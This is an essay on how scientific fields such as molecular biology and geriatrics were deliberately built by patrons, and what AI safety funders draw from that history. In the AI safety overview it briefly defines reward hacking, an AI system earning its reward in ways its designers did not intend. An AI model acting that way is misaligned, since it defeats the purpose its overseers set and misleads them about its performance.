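# How scientific fields have been built on purpose, and what AI safety can learn from them

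## What is deliberate field-building, and why does AI safety look to history?

Field-building is deliberate work to create or enlarge a research field, as distinct from doing the research itself. Foundations have done it for over a century, and so have governments and armies at various times. *Philanthropy as Field Builder*, the Rockefeller Foundation's essay on its own past, begins in 1909, when John D. Rockefeller started a commission against hookworm in the American South. The commission brought together doctors, engineers and local governments. The foundation counts the result as the beginning of public health as a field, which is a large claim for one campaign. Molecular biology and bioethics also had patrons who deliberately helped them grow. AI safety has such patrons today, and some of its funders have studied the older cases to learn what worked.

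### The parts of a field

Scholars of higher education have no agreed definition of an academic discipline. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, lists six criteria: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge about it, theories that organize that knowledge, a technical language, suitable research methods, and institutions (taught subjects, departments and professional associations). Krishnan gives institutions the most weight because a discipline cannot train its next generation without them. Some disciplines don't meet every criterion. Universities treat English literature as a discipline, for example, though it has neither a unifying method nor a stable object of study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, require only a "recognizably cohesive community of researchers" with a common subject matter.

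Someone who wants to build a field can usefully define it as a body of researchers with shared problems, methods, training, journals, jobs and funding. A topic may have several of these for decades without getting the rest.

Cryonics, for example, is the practice of preserving people at low temperature when medicine cannot save them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) reports that cryonics has had a shared problem, committed practitioners and a few loyal donors since the 1960s, along with companies that offer the service. But it has very little research money and no place in normal medical practice, and most scientists are very skeptical of it. According to one cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, researchers in the neighboring science of cryobiology changed their professional bylaws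 to keep cryonicists out.

### Levers and patrons

A lever is a tool that a field-builder can use to supply a missing part. A patron is the foundation, agency, company or donor that pays for it, and a program officer is the person inside the patron who chooses what and whom to fund. The usual levers are these:

| Lever | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Fellowships | Pay people to enter the field, often as students or soon after a doctorate |
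| Centers | Give researchers full-time jobs, and colleagues who work on the same problems |
| Workshops | Let scattered researchers meet, compare results and agree on what to work on |
| Summer schools | Teach the field's methods in a few weeks to people who trained in something else |
| Instruments | Put equipment, computers or shared data within reach of more laboratories |
| Chairs | Create a lasting university post whose holder can teach and supervise students |
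| Journals | Publish work that editors in older fields would turn away, with referees who understand it |
| Societies | Keep members in touch between meetings and represent the field to outsiders |
| Requests for proposals | Announce a problem and a sum of money, to draw in researchers from elsewhere |
| Government commissions | Ask the field's experts for official advice, which gives them public standing |

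In the United States, one patron used many of these methods at once to expand geriatrics. By the early 1980s the field already had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was small relative to the aging baby-boom generation. The John A. Hartford Foundation withdrew from its other areas to focus almost exclusively on geriatrics. It paid for centers, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, new curricula, and training for the trainers. It also worked with grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, so that schools would have their own reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants in geriatrics, worth $451 million. Some of the grants disappointed, and the Veterans Administration may have done more for the specialty than Hartford did, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation.

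American environmentalism, a political movement more than a research field, grew mainly for reasons other than foundation funding. A history based only on the foundations' grant files would greatly overstate their role. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53% in a Gallup poll. Foundations gave early funding to nearly all the environmental organizations that activists founded in these years, but large donors helped with hardly any of the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day in 1970. Senator Henry Jackson was responsible for the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which later became one of the movement's main tools in court. The major environmental groups played almost no part in its passage.

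Funders also differ in how much they steer. Karnofsky (2013), in *Challenges of Passive Funding*, calls a funder passive if it chooses among other people's proposals, and active if it helps write the strategy and then finds partners to carry it out. Karnofsky's example of an active funder is the Gates Foundation, which was integral to creating GAVI, the vaccine alliance, and then became one of its major funders. The Rockefeller Foundation was closer to the passive end in 1955, when a group of mathematicians asked it to pay for a summer conference at Dartmouth on what they called "artificial intelligence". The foundation gave them the money, though it replied that the field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly".

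Karnofsky was writing for the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose grantmaking arm later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. He had at first wanted to be as passive as possible, reasoning that grantees know their own field better than a funder does and should lead. But the big charities had no finished plans ready. They wrote detailed proposals for a particular funder, often together with that funder, so ideas that no funder had shown interest in mostly stayed unwritten. One of Karnofsky's examples is Dario Amodei, then an academic and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei helped start Vannevar, a group of scientists who wanted to make research more efficient, partly because he had heard that a funder might care about the subject, although nobody had promised any money.

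Young fields have few people to send in proposals. Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1*, concludes that when an issue gets little attention, the funder may have to build the field itself by calling meetings, arguing in public that the issue matters, and helping to create organizations that should exist but don't. Open Philanthropy saw research on the risks of advanced AI in much the same way.

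### What AI safety is

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated very capable AI as a possible threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then gave engineers five technical problems to work on. These included reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. The field has since become much more experimental. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts foundations and strategy as 67% of the field's notable events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more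 than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts current technical work into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient to the failures that still occur.

AI safety researchers disagree about what their field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should include any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They find that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the field's scope has since widened somewhat in response to critics. The boundary matters to funders because it affects who counts as an expert, who works with whom and which projects get money.

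Some parts of AI safety as a field are much more developed than others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists two programs that match beginners with mentors, seven research institutes, a conference, a workshop series and several grantmakers for newcomers. Governments have also provided something close to a commission. The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated a series of expert reports, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues.

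AI safety's academic parts look weaker. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and left behind academia's problems, and perhaps some of its strengths. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), summarized in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found a close-knit community that worked through online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and relied heavily on trust and reputation. The gap would fall under institutions, the item on Krishnan's checklist that lets a discipline outlast its founders.

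### Muehlhauser's survey of earlier fields

AI safety's interest in the history of field-building came largely from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* calls it "the donor that started it all". Open Philanthropy's staff had found surprisingly little to read about how to do their job. Karnofsky complained of this in 2015, and the organization set up a History of Philanthropy project to produce some of the missing material, including Muehlhauser's 2017 report. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment later took a similar approach, asking on an effective altruism forum how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining.

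Muehlhauser collected candidate cases from Open Philanthropy's earlier historical work, an almanac of American philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose which to examine more closely mainly by how much they resembled research on AI risk, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and whether good sources were easy to get. His report covers eight cases: bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, environmentalism, animal welfare campaigns, neoliberalism and the American conservative legal movement.

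The eight cases are an odd sample for this purpose. Half are political or advocacy movements, whose members want laws and votes at least as much as findings. AI risk research was also far smaller and more philosophical in mid-2016 than in 2026, so a case that looked similar then may not look similar now. The pool also leaned toward success, because part of it came from a casebook of what Open Philanthropy describes as "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives". This invites survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that succeeded. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which both stayed small, are the only cases that do much to offset it.

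The depth of research varied as well. Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for the whole project, but only bioethics got "a fairly thorough look". The other accounts are quicker and mostly leave out specific citations to save time. Muehlhauser wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on one book by Steven Teles. The main source on Hartford's geriatrics program was one conversation.

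Muehlhauser drew two general conclusions from this. The first is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods for building a young field, and these methods often work. He lists workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centers and requests for proposals for academic research, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy. The second is that fields vary greatly. The money may come from a few large philanthropists, many small donors, governments or companies. The philanthropists may be active or passive, and growth may come mostly from the builders' efforts or from outside events, such as a change in world politics.

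The word "often" in Muehlhauser's first conclusion is a weak basis for setting a budget, because he does not count the workshops and centers that led nowhere, or compare fields that had such help with similar fields that did without. The conclusion does support a more modest but still useful point. The successful patrons paid for the things one would naturally think of, and do not seem to have known a trick that everyone else missed.

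The second conclusion limits the first. If fields differ so much in their funders and circumstances, the same fellowship program could succeed in one and fail in another. Muehlhauser makes this point about neoliberalism. Its backers invested in academics and think tanks for decades, but its policies also happened to benefit large companies and rich individuals, who could afford to promote them. A movement without such natural donors might copy the strategy and get much less from it. Teles, whom Muehlhauser quotes, warns people who hope to imitate the legal conservatives against "mimicking rather than learning".

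Muehlhauser warns that the summary of bioethics, the best-researched case, "might be substantially wrong", and that the others are even more likely to contain mistakes. Muehlhauser has the impression that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early philanthropists, "but it's hard to know for sure", and could not tell from the readings whether those philanthropists had been active or passive. Cryonics may have grown slowly partly because its advocates sought publicity and were rude about neighboring sciences, or its doubtful feasibility may be the whole explanation.

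The survey therefore gives a patron of AI safety a list of methods but does not rank them. Ranking them requires more detailed histories of particular fields, which must establish which methods worked, how long they took, and whether the patron's work caused the field to grow or merely coincided with its growth. Hartford had been building up geriatrics for about thirty years by 2012, and many people in AI safety do not expect to have that long. The hardest thing to judge is which lessons from medicine or law in the 1970s apply to a field that studies a technology private companies are still building.

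## What makes a new line of research become a recognised field?

Since the 1960s, sociologists of science have studied why some new lines of research gain departments, journals and jobs while others stay on the margins. Most think good ideas are not enough, but they disagree about what else matters most: careers, close-knit groups, well-placed allies, or control over who counts as a scientist.

### Careers and close groups

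*Social factors in the origins of a new science* (Ben-David and Collins, 1966) asked why experimental psychology took off in Germany in the late nineteenth century, when people in France and Britain had similar ideas. It attributed the difference to the academic job market. German physiology had high prestige but few openings, because fairly young professors already held most of its chairs. Philosophy had more openings but less scientific prestige. Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, moved to a chair in philosophy, brought laboratory methods with him, and founded a psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879.

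Ben-David and Collins used the term "role hybridization" for what happens when a person moves into a different kind of post, keeps the methods of the old one, and so creates a new job that students can train for. French and British writers on psychology mostly had other secure roles, so they had little reason to create a new one and left few students to continue the work.

Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, doubts that this account fits anyone except Wundt. Wundt counted seventeen assistants by 1909. Five of them went on to teach at Leipzig and four abroad, and only three found permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. The rest apparently left psychology. This weakens the claim that Wundt's move started "sustained growth" in Germany, where experimental psychologists went on competing for chairs in philosophy. It weakens the broader idea that fields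 need careers less, since a shortage of posts would explain the slow growth well.

Nicholas Mullins, who studied small groups of theorists in the early 1970s, paid more attention to how members of a young field deal with each other. He described four stages. At first, scattered people work on similar problems with few ties between them. They then form a network, write to each other regularly, and someone publishes a statement of the group's aims. In the cluster stage, a core of members and students gathers at one or two institutions and begins to see itself as a group, often in conflict with the parent discipline. Finally, the students take jobs elsewhere, the group becomes an ordinary specialty with its own meetings and journals, and the early closeness fades.

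A group can stall at any of these stages. Mullins thought a group needed an intellectual leader, who supplied the ideas, and an organizational leader, who found money, jobs and places to publish. One person could fill both roles.

### Scientific and intellectual movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) combined this older work with research on political protest. A scientific/intellectual movement (SIM) is an organized collective effort to win acceptance for a contested research program. The article lists six defining features of SIMs. *R5* (2023), a reader's detailed notes on the article, summarizes these features and the reasoning behind the theory.

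A SIM has a fairly coherent program that its core members consciously share, though they may disagree over the details. Its practices go against what most people in the discipline expect; if nobody objected, the researchers wouldn't need a movement. A SIM is also political, because its members want to change who gets attention, money and power, even if they don't hope to take over the whole discipline. Its members coordinate their efforts, and it lasts for a limited time. Some SIMs raise a neglected topic, while others bring a new theory or method to an old one or try to redraw the borders between disciplines.

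Frickel and Gross then offer four propositions about when SIMs appear and succeed, each of which holds only if other things are equal.

A scientific or intellectual movement (SIM) is more likely to emerge when prominent people in a discipline are unhappy with its main direction. Breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career, so Frickel and Gross doubt that ambition alone explains why people do it. They think a real grievance must come first. Senior scholars are best placed to act on one because they have secure jobs, resources and freedom. Political movements, by contrast, have seldom had leaders from the social elite. One of their examples of a SIM is ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life, which grew out of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's opposition to the dominant theorist Talcott Parsons.

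**Access to resources.** Members of a SIM still have to teach, publish and apply for grants, so they need money, jobs and journals that will take their work. A tight academic job market can help a SIM at first because it encourages dissent, but members must eventually get secure posts. Prestige is also scarce, because scholars can give serious attention to only a few rival positions at once. Less famous members help by doing the routine research that makes the program look productive, organizing conferences and editing journals.

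The more places a scientific/intellectual movement (SIM) has where members can meet possible recruits over a long period, the more likely it is to succeed. Frickel and Gross borrow the term "micromobilization contexts" for these places, which include laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. Departments with graduate programs are especially useful because students there are still choosing what to work on.

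Members of a scientific or intellectual movement have to frame their ideas so that they "resonate" with people already in the discipline. Scholars prefer work that fits their picture of themselves, for example as rigorous experimenters or social critics. Members also explain what unites them, tell a story about where the movement came from, and distinguish themselves from competitors.

Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term boundary work for how scientists distinguish themselves from competitors by marking some people or ideas as outside their science. He studied where scientists draw the line in practice. Philosophers and sociologists had long looked instead for a feature that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's requirement that evidence could in principle refute a theory, but these features kept turning up outside science or proved not to be typical of what scientists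 do. In one of Gieryn's examples, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed experiment and practical benefits when arguing against the clergy, but theory and disinterested curiosity when comparing scientists with engineers.

A new field can hold together by distinguishing itself from rivals, even when its members have little else in common. According to *Where did the new economic sociology come from* (2018), that subfield owed its relative unity more to setting itself apart from rivals, including neo-Marxism and "socioeconomics", than to a particular approach. Its two main currents, network analysis and neo-institutionalism, had barely drawn on each other until their followers adopted a common label. Support from the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, then quickly gave the subfield institutional standing. The subfield grew far more slowly in Europe, which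 suggests that the foundation's support was important, though American and European universities differ in many other ways.

### Can the movement theory fail?

Frickel and Gross used failed movements as well as successful ones, so they avoided the crudest form of survivorship bias. But they chose cases to illustrate their theory rather than drawing a sample, so readers can't tell from the article how many movements had all four advantages and still failed, or had none and succeeded.

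The theory's definition of success is also loose. A successful scientific/intellectual movement (SIM) gains followers, prestige and "some level of institutional stability", which could mean one department or a hundred. In the theory, secure jobs are both a cause of success and part of it. A historian who finds that successful movements had more jobs than failed ones may therefore learn very little about whether the jobs or the success came first.

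The proposition about framing is the hardest to test, because one can always explain a movement's failure by saying that its message did not resonate, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured resonance beforehand. The job market raises a similar problem, since both a shortage of jobs and a good supply of them can count in a movement's favor. Frickel and Gross could reply that a shortage helps at the start and a good supply helps later, but they would then need to specify when the change happens. *R5* calls the framework "highly usable" and jokes that it would be good to cite for "self-evident" claims.

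The essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* criticises Frickel and Gross on a more basic point, that they mainly list conditions that help or hinder a movement and only sketch how those conditions work. It favours close accounts of how particular institutions and networks changed particular disciplines, and considers "general theory" too grand a name for Frickel and Gross's work.

In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel discusses the theory with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization. Frickel says that as a recipe for changing a discipline, the theory is a product "still under development". Its most obvious users would be academics who want to change the direction of research in their own field. Frickel thinks they often believe, wrongly, that the best new ideas win by themselves.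 He thinks new ideas are necessary, but that they win because their supporters build alliances and organize against the opposition.

Later scholars had mostly added to the theory without challenging its basic argument. Frickel found this encouraging, but it also means that the theory had not faced many hard tests. Frickel agreed that case studies alone were not enough to test it, and asked for explicit comparisons to show whether movements emerge in the same way in different disciplines and countries, whether some universities are better at nurturing them, and whether some areas of scholarship rarely produce any. Frickel also wondered whether new fields come in waves, as protests do, since social psychology and criminology appeared around the 1930s and women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. It was difficult to find a systematic way to identify movements across disciplines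 and decades, but Frickel thought that publication data might help.

### Measuring a field as it forms

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, collected papers on eight topics through keyword and citation searches and had experts check each collection. They then drew a network for each topic, with a point for every author and a link between any two who had written a paper together.

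The authors compared the number of links with the number of authors as each network grew, using the formula links = *A* × (authors)^α, where *A* and α are constants for each topic. If α is 1, links grow in proportion to authors, and newcomers leave the network no more closely connected than before. If α is above 1, the average author gains co-authors as the field grows. At α = 1.38, doubling the number of authors raises the number of links per author by about 30%. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, an earlier report on the same work, give these figures:

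| Topic | Years | Publications | Authors | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1981–2005 | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 9,766 | 25,022 | 1.36 |
| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.21 |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.21 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2005 | 30,521 | 25,464 | 1.17 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1960–2005 | 11,074 | 14,620 | 1.12 |
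| H5N1 influenza | 1984–2005 | 604 | 1,281 | 1.05 |
| Cold fusion | 1980–2005 | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 |

In the successful fields, authors began in small separate clusters, which later merged into one large cluster containing most of the field's authors. This never happened in cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. Bettencourt and Kaiser think that shared concepts and techniques made the merging possible by giving separate groups something to collaborate on. Quantum computing grew slightly for years before 1994–95 without becoming more connected, which they attribute to the lack of a common framework.

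They also suggest that postdoctoral researchers connect the clusters by moving between institutions every few years. Postdoctoral posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, so people move less often, which might explain why the biomedical networks connected more slowly. This explanation is preliminary, but it would give a patron a reason to pay for fellowships that move people between groups.

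The number of authors at which the merging happens varies widely between fields. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) found that it happened at 171 authors in quantum computing, 1,460 in nanotechnology and 6,285 in sustainability science. They propose that policymakers could treat the merging as a sign that a topic has become a full field.

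A much larger test is a reason for caution about that. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 preprints in condensed matter physics into 50 topics by their wording. Authors merged into a dense cluster in 22 of the topics, formed a looser one in 17, and showed little or no merging in 9. Some experimental topics that had not merged did so in a database with better coverage. The large cluster also formed much later or never if links between collaborators expired after a few years.

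So a field without one large cluster may still be well established, perhaps because its laboratories seldom work together. Nor does a large cluster prove that a field exists, since Bettencourt and Kaiser point out that huge collections of patents or papers from many fields can merge in the same way. The 2009 comparison also had only one clear failure, cold fusion, and can't show whether it failed because its researchers stayed apart or whether they stayed apart because they had no reliable result to build on. The second seems more likely, in which case a patron who paid for more cold fusion workshops would have wasted the money.

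### Fields begun by outsiders

Sometimes the people who start a field come from outside the discipline whose help they need. The early advocates of AI safety, for example, included Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who worked outside universities, while most of the relevant technical experts were computer scientists.

Frickel and Gross's propositions imply that such a field will grow slowly until prominent insiders share the complaint. Outsiders may bring money, but they usually can't offer prestige in the discipline or regular contact with its graduate students. They would also have to restate their concerns as problems that insiders already find interesting. The theory does allow newcomers to start a movement. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* describes how women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s found that its accepted wisdom did not fit their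 experience. But they had joined the discipline, which suggests that outsiders should try to do the same.

Ben-David and Collins would look first at what jobs a new field offers. Outsiders with ideas but no jobs to offer would resemble the French and British writers on psychology, who had few successors. Ben-David and Collins would expect a field to grow when well-trained insiders who face a crowded job market can move into it without losing much status. A patron could create such jobs, though a job at a new institute might not have the status of a university chair.

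On Mullins's account, outsiders could form a network on their own through letters and meetings, but then get stuck for lack of students. They would need a training center and a good organizer. They could also expect more conflict with the parent discipline once they had a cluster, because by then they would be recruiting its students.

Gieryn's work suggests that insiders care most about their field's boundary when outsiders compete with them for money or public authority, or threaten their reputation. Insiders may then call the outsiders amateurs or unscientific, as cryobiologists did when they kept cryonicists out of their society.

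The network studies give the easiest prediction to check. Insiders and outsiders should at first publish in separate clusters, which should merge if the two groups find methods they can share. Co-authorship data would miss much of the early activity in a field whose members argue on forums and in unpublished drafts, although Bettencourt and Kaiser expect that informal exchanges would show a similar pattern if someone could measure them.

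## Did the Rockefeller Foundation create molecular biology?

Molecular biology explains what living cells do by studying the structure and behavior of their large molecules, especially proteins and nucleic acids such as DNA. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired the mathematician Warren Weaver to run its natural sciences division. For nearly two decades he put most of the division's effort into applying physics and chemistry to biology. The Philanthropy Roundtable, in *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". In 2026 an admirer urged AI's new donors to copy Weaver.

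The record supports only the claim that the Rockefeller Foundation helped create molecular biology. Weaver paid physical scientists to bring their instruments into biology when few other funders would. But much of the thinking about genes came from people outside his plans, and governments paid for most of the discipline's later growth.

### A mathematician with a budget

In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly gave universities buildings and endowments. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976) reports that one board spent $16 million on the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and that only 1.6% of it went directly to research. The trustees worried that if they chose particular projects, critics would accuse them of dictating to scientists. But the universities were growing too large for the foundation's fixed endowment, so it could keep its influence only by doing less. A reorganization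 in 1928, led by the lawyer Raymond Fosdick, gave the foundation's officers much more say over which research to support.

Weaver came from the University of Wisconsin, where he had written a physics textbook with Max Mason, who had since become the foundation's president. According to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Weaver told the trustees in his job interview that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology. He added that he was the wrong man to run a biology program because he had no training in the field. They hired him anyway and gave him roughly $2 million a year, a large share of all the money for scientific research in the United States.

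The focus that admirers praise in Weaver's program came partly from a shortage of money. His first plan, in the fall of 1932, proposed to support psychology, the earth and atmosphere, the structure of matter and the theory of probability along with biology. Mason cut nearly all of this, and the trustees dropped the earth sciences in 1934, when the Depression had reduced the foundation's income. Kohler thinks the hard times helped Weaver by removing projects that would have distracted him.

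### Weaver's method

Weaver chose fields first and people second. Rockefeller officers had previously looked mainly for outstanding scientists and institutions, whatever their subject. The program statement of 1933 put the subject first, though it kept a small reserve for opportunities that nobody could predict. Weaver looked for fields with some success behind them and a good chance of much more, where a moderate sum would soon show results. Kohler's account of his reports from 1936 to 1938 shows how he applied this test:

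| Field | Weaver's assessment | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | The best place to use the new physical instruments | Gave it more projects than any other field |
| Genetics | Well established, with the chemistry of the gene open to study | Funded it, including George Beadle's early work on how genes act |
| Embryology | Small and healthy, but years away from useful X-ray and chemical analysis | Let it stay small |
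| Nutrition | Important, but government and drug companies already paid for it | Funded only the biochemistry of vitamins |
| Biophysics | No common problems, departments or secure jobs | Left it for others to build |

The decision on biophysics fits badly with Weaver's reputation as a creator of fields. He called biophysics "an orphan subject" and knew it needed chairs, laboratories and systematic recruitment. The foundation was unwilling to take that on in 1938, and Weaver recommended the subject to another, newer foundation that might have the faith and patience. He put Rockefeller money mainly into disciplines that already had students and laboratories, and tried to change how scientists in them worked.

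Weaver and his staff visited laboratories across the United States and Europe to find people to fund. At first he relied on committees of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, to pick candidates, but he increasingly picked them himself as he learned the subject. Many were young and not yet well known. In biochemistry he passed over the older American leaders almost entirely and gave most of the grants to chemists, physicists, physiologists and mathematicians. He also set up fellowships for work on what he then called "vital processes".

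Weaver's main tool was the project grant, which paid about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. A typical grant brought together a physical scientist and a biologist to apply a particular technique to a biological problem, and their university covered the overheads. Weaver had hoped to rely on larger grants to whole institutions, but the financial crisis of 1933–34 stopped those. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in endocrinology and nutrition, and 6 in genetics. At the usual rate they would have cost about $260,000 a year, so the new program began as a small part of the budget while the foundation paid out money it had promised in the 1920s.

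Many of the grants were for instruments. In Uppsala, the chemist The Svedberg used Rockefeller money to develop the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink through it. Heavier molecules generally sink faster, so chemists could estimate a protein's weight from how fast it sank. The foundation then paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. It also supported work at Columbia University and in Copenhagen with isotopes, unusual forms of common atoms that biochemists could follow through the body. William Astbury, at Leeds, used X-ray crystallography, a way to work out how atoms are arranged from how they scatter X-rays.

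When the economy improved, Weaver could make bigger grants again. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala among the major recipients. In 1938 the foundation's annual report opened its science section with sixteen pages under the heading "Molecular Biology", probably the first use of the term.

Several eminent scientists objected to this way of running research. When the trustees asked for outside opinions in 1934, the sharpest criticism came from Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, a separate laboratory whose department heads could work on whatever they liked. Flexner said that physical methods were general tools and didn't amount to a program. He disliked seeing mathematicians and physicists dominate biology, and he expected scientists to follow the grants instead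 of their own interests. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, supported Weaver but warned against expecting quick answers. Edsall was about right in predicting a slow accumulation of knowledge that would probably prove profoundly important within "a few decades".

In 1936 Weaver wrote that a considerable part of the money had paid for more research without significantly changing its nature or quality. The changes he hoped for had mostly yet to happen. Some of the funded projects also look odd today, such as a study of "mitogenic radiation", which dividing cells supposedly gave off.

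Weaver estimated that the program granted roughly $90 million between 1932 and his retirement in 1959. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the main initiative to 1933–1951, so building the field probably cost well below $90 million. In 1951 Weaver presented a plan to move the money elsewhere, and he turned to agriculture in Latin America. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* attributes the shift to federal money replacing foundation money as the main support for basic medical research, a change Weaver had argued against. Abir-Am's *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (2010) describes how the foundation went from "solitary splendor" between the wars to a "me too" agenda in the 1950s.

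### Fifteen of eighteen Nobel laureates

Admirers of the program often cite the statistic that 15 of the 18 Nobel laureates in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller support, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. Rees took this from Weaver, who was looking for objective evidence that his program had mattered. Weaver credited a count that George Beadle made in the late 1960s. The count may have first appeared in Beadle's chapter on foundations and modern biology in a 1967 book, which the Philanthropy Roundtable cites.

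Beadle knew the subject as well as anyone, but he was hardly a neutral judge, since he was one of Weaver's grantees and had shared the 1958 prize. Later writers have raised his number. The Linda Hall Library reports that 17 of the 18 had received Rockefeller money, that Weaver handed out all of it, and that he named the field in 1936.

The nineteen years are the most impressive part, because the foundation found most of these people early in their careers, before they were famous. But the count includes anyone involved in "one or another aspect" of molecular biology, and Beadle decided who belonged after the prizes were known. It also doesn't show how much each person received, or whether the money paid for the prizewinning work.

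The comparison is also flawed because when one foundation supplies a large share of a country's research money, most of that country's best scientists will have had a grant from it at some point. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline* includes laureates such as Otto Warburg, who won in 1931, before Weaver arrived. Linus Pauling, the Caltech chemist who won in 1954, also had a grant from Mason's time. Judging whether 15 of 18 is remarkable would require the share of comparable biologists who had Rockefeller support and won nothing, and Beadle's count doesn't include them. The count is good evidence that the foundation's officers could spot talent, but much weaker evidence that the field depended on them.

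### The phage group

One grantee's career offers better evidence. The foundation supported the German physicist Max Delbrück from 1937 to the mid-1940s. In 1967 he wrote to Weaver that without this support "I would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology". A grateful letter to a former patron deserves some skepticism, but Delbrück had no obvious reason to exaggerate thirty years later. The foundation let him continue in a field he had already entered. He had co-written a study of gene mutation in 1935, and a lecture by the physicist Niels Bohr had made him hope to find new physical laws in living things.

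In 1938 Delbrück began to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, joined him in 1942. They wanted to know how a virus copies itself, which they saw as the simplest form of the problem of heredity. The phage group that formed around them was small and loose, but Delbrück persuaded its members to work on the same few phages so they could compare results.

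In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory on Long Island. In about three weeks it taught newcomers to handle phages well enough to do their own experiments. The basic technique is to dilute a sample of virus, spread it over a dish of bacteria, and count the clear spots that appear. Each spot forms where a virus particle infected a cell and the particle's descendants killed the neighboring cells. This required little more than glassware and an incubator, so a physicist could switch fields without a large grant or a second degree. Leo Szilard, who had worked on the atomic bomb, took the course in 1947. The course ran every summer for 26 years and became the field's main way of recruiting people from other sciences.

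The course did much of what Weaver wanted, but Delbrück designed it, and it relied on a biological method instead of the expensive physical instruments that Weaver favored. Nicholas Mullins based his four stages of a new specialty, described in the previous section, partly on the phage group. The group had the leader, shared problem and training center that such groups need, and the foundation's contribution was to keep its leader, Delbrück, employed.

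Scientists and historians disagree about how much credit the group deserves. Gunther Stent, one of its members, called it the main root of molecular biology. John Kendrew, a British crystallographer, replied that there were two roots, the American phage workers and the British researchers who studied the three-dimensional structure of large molecules. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, considers even this account too simple because it neglects the people who worked on plant viruses, proteins and cell chemistry.

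### What the historians disagree about

Kohler's 1976 article describes Weaver as a new kind of figure, a "manager of science" who set priorities across several disciplines without running a laboratory. Kohler does not claim that the idea of explaining life by physics and chemistry was original to Weaver. Many biologists already hoped to do this, and others knew from experience how hard it was. As an outsider, Weaver had the advantage of thinking about problems without regard to the borders between departments. Kohler sees the clearest effect in biochemistry, where a new generation that could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge emerged in the late 1930s.

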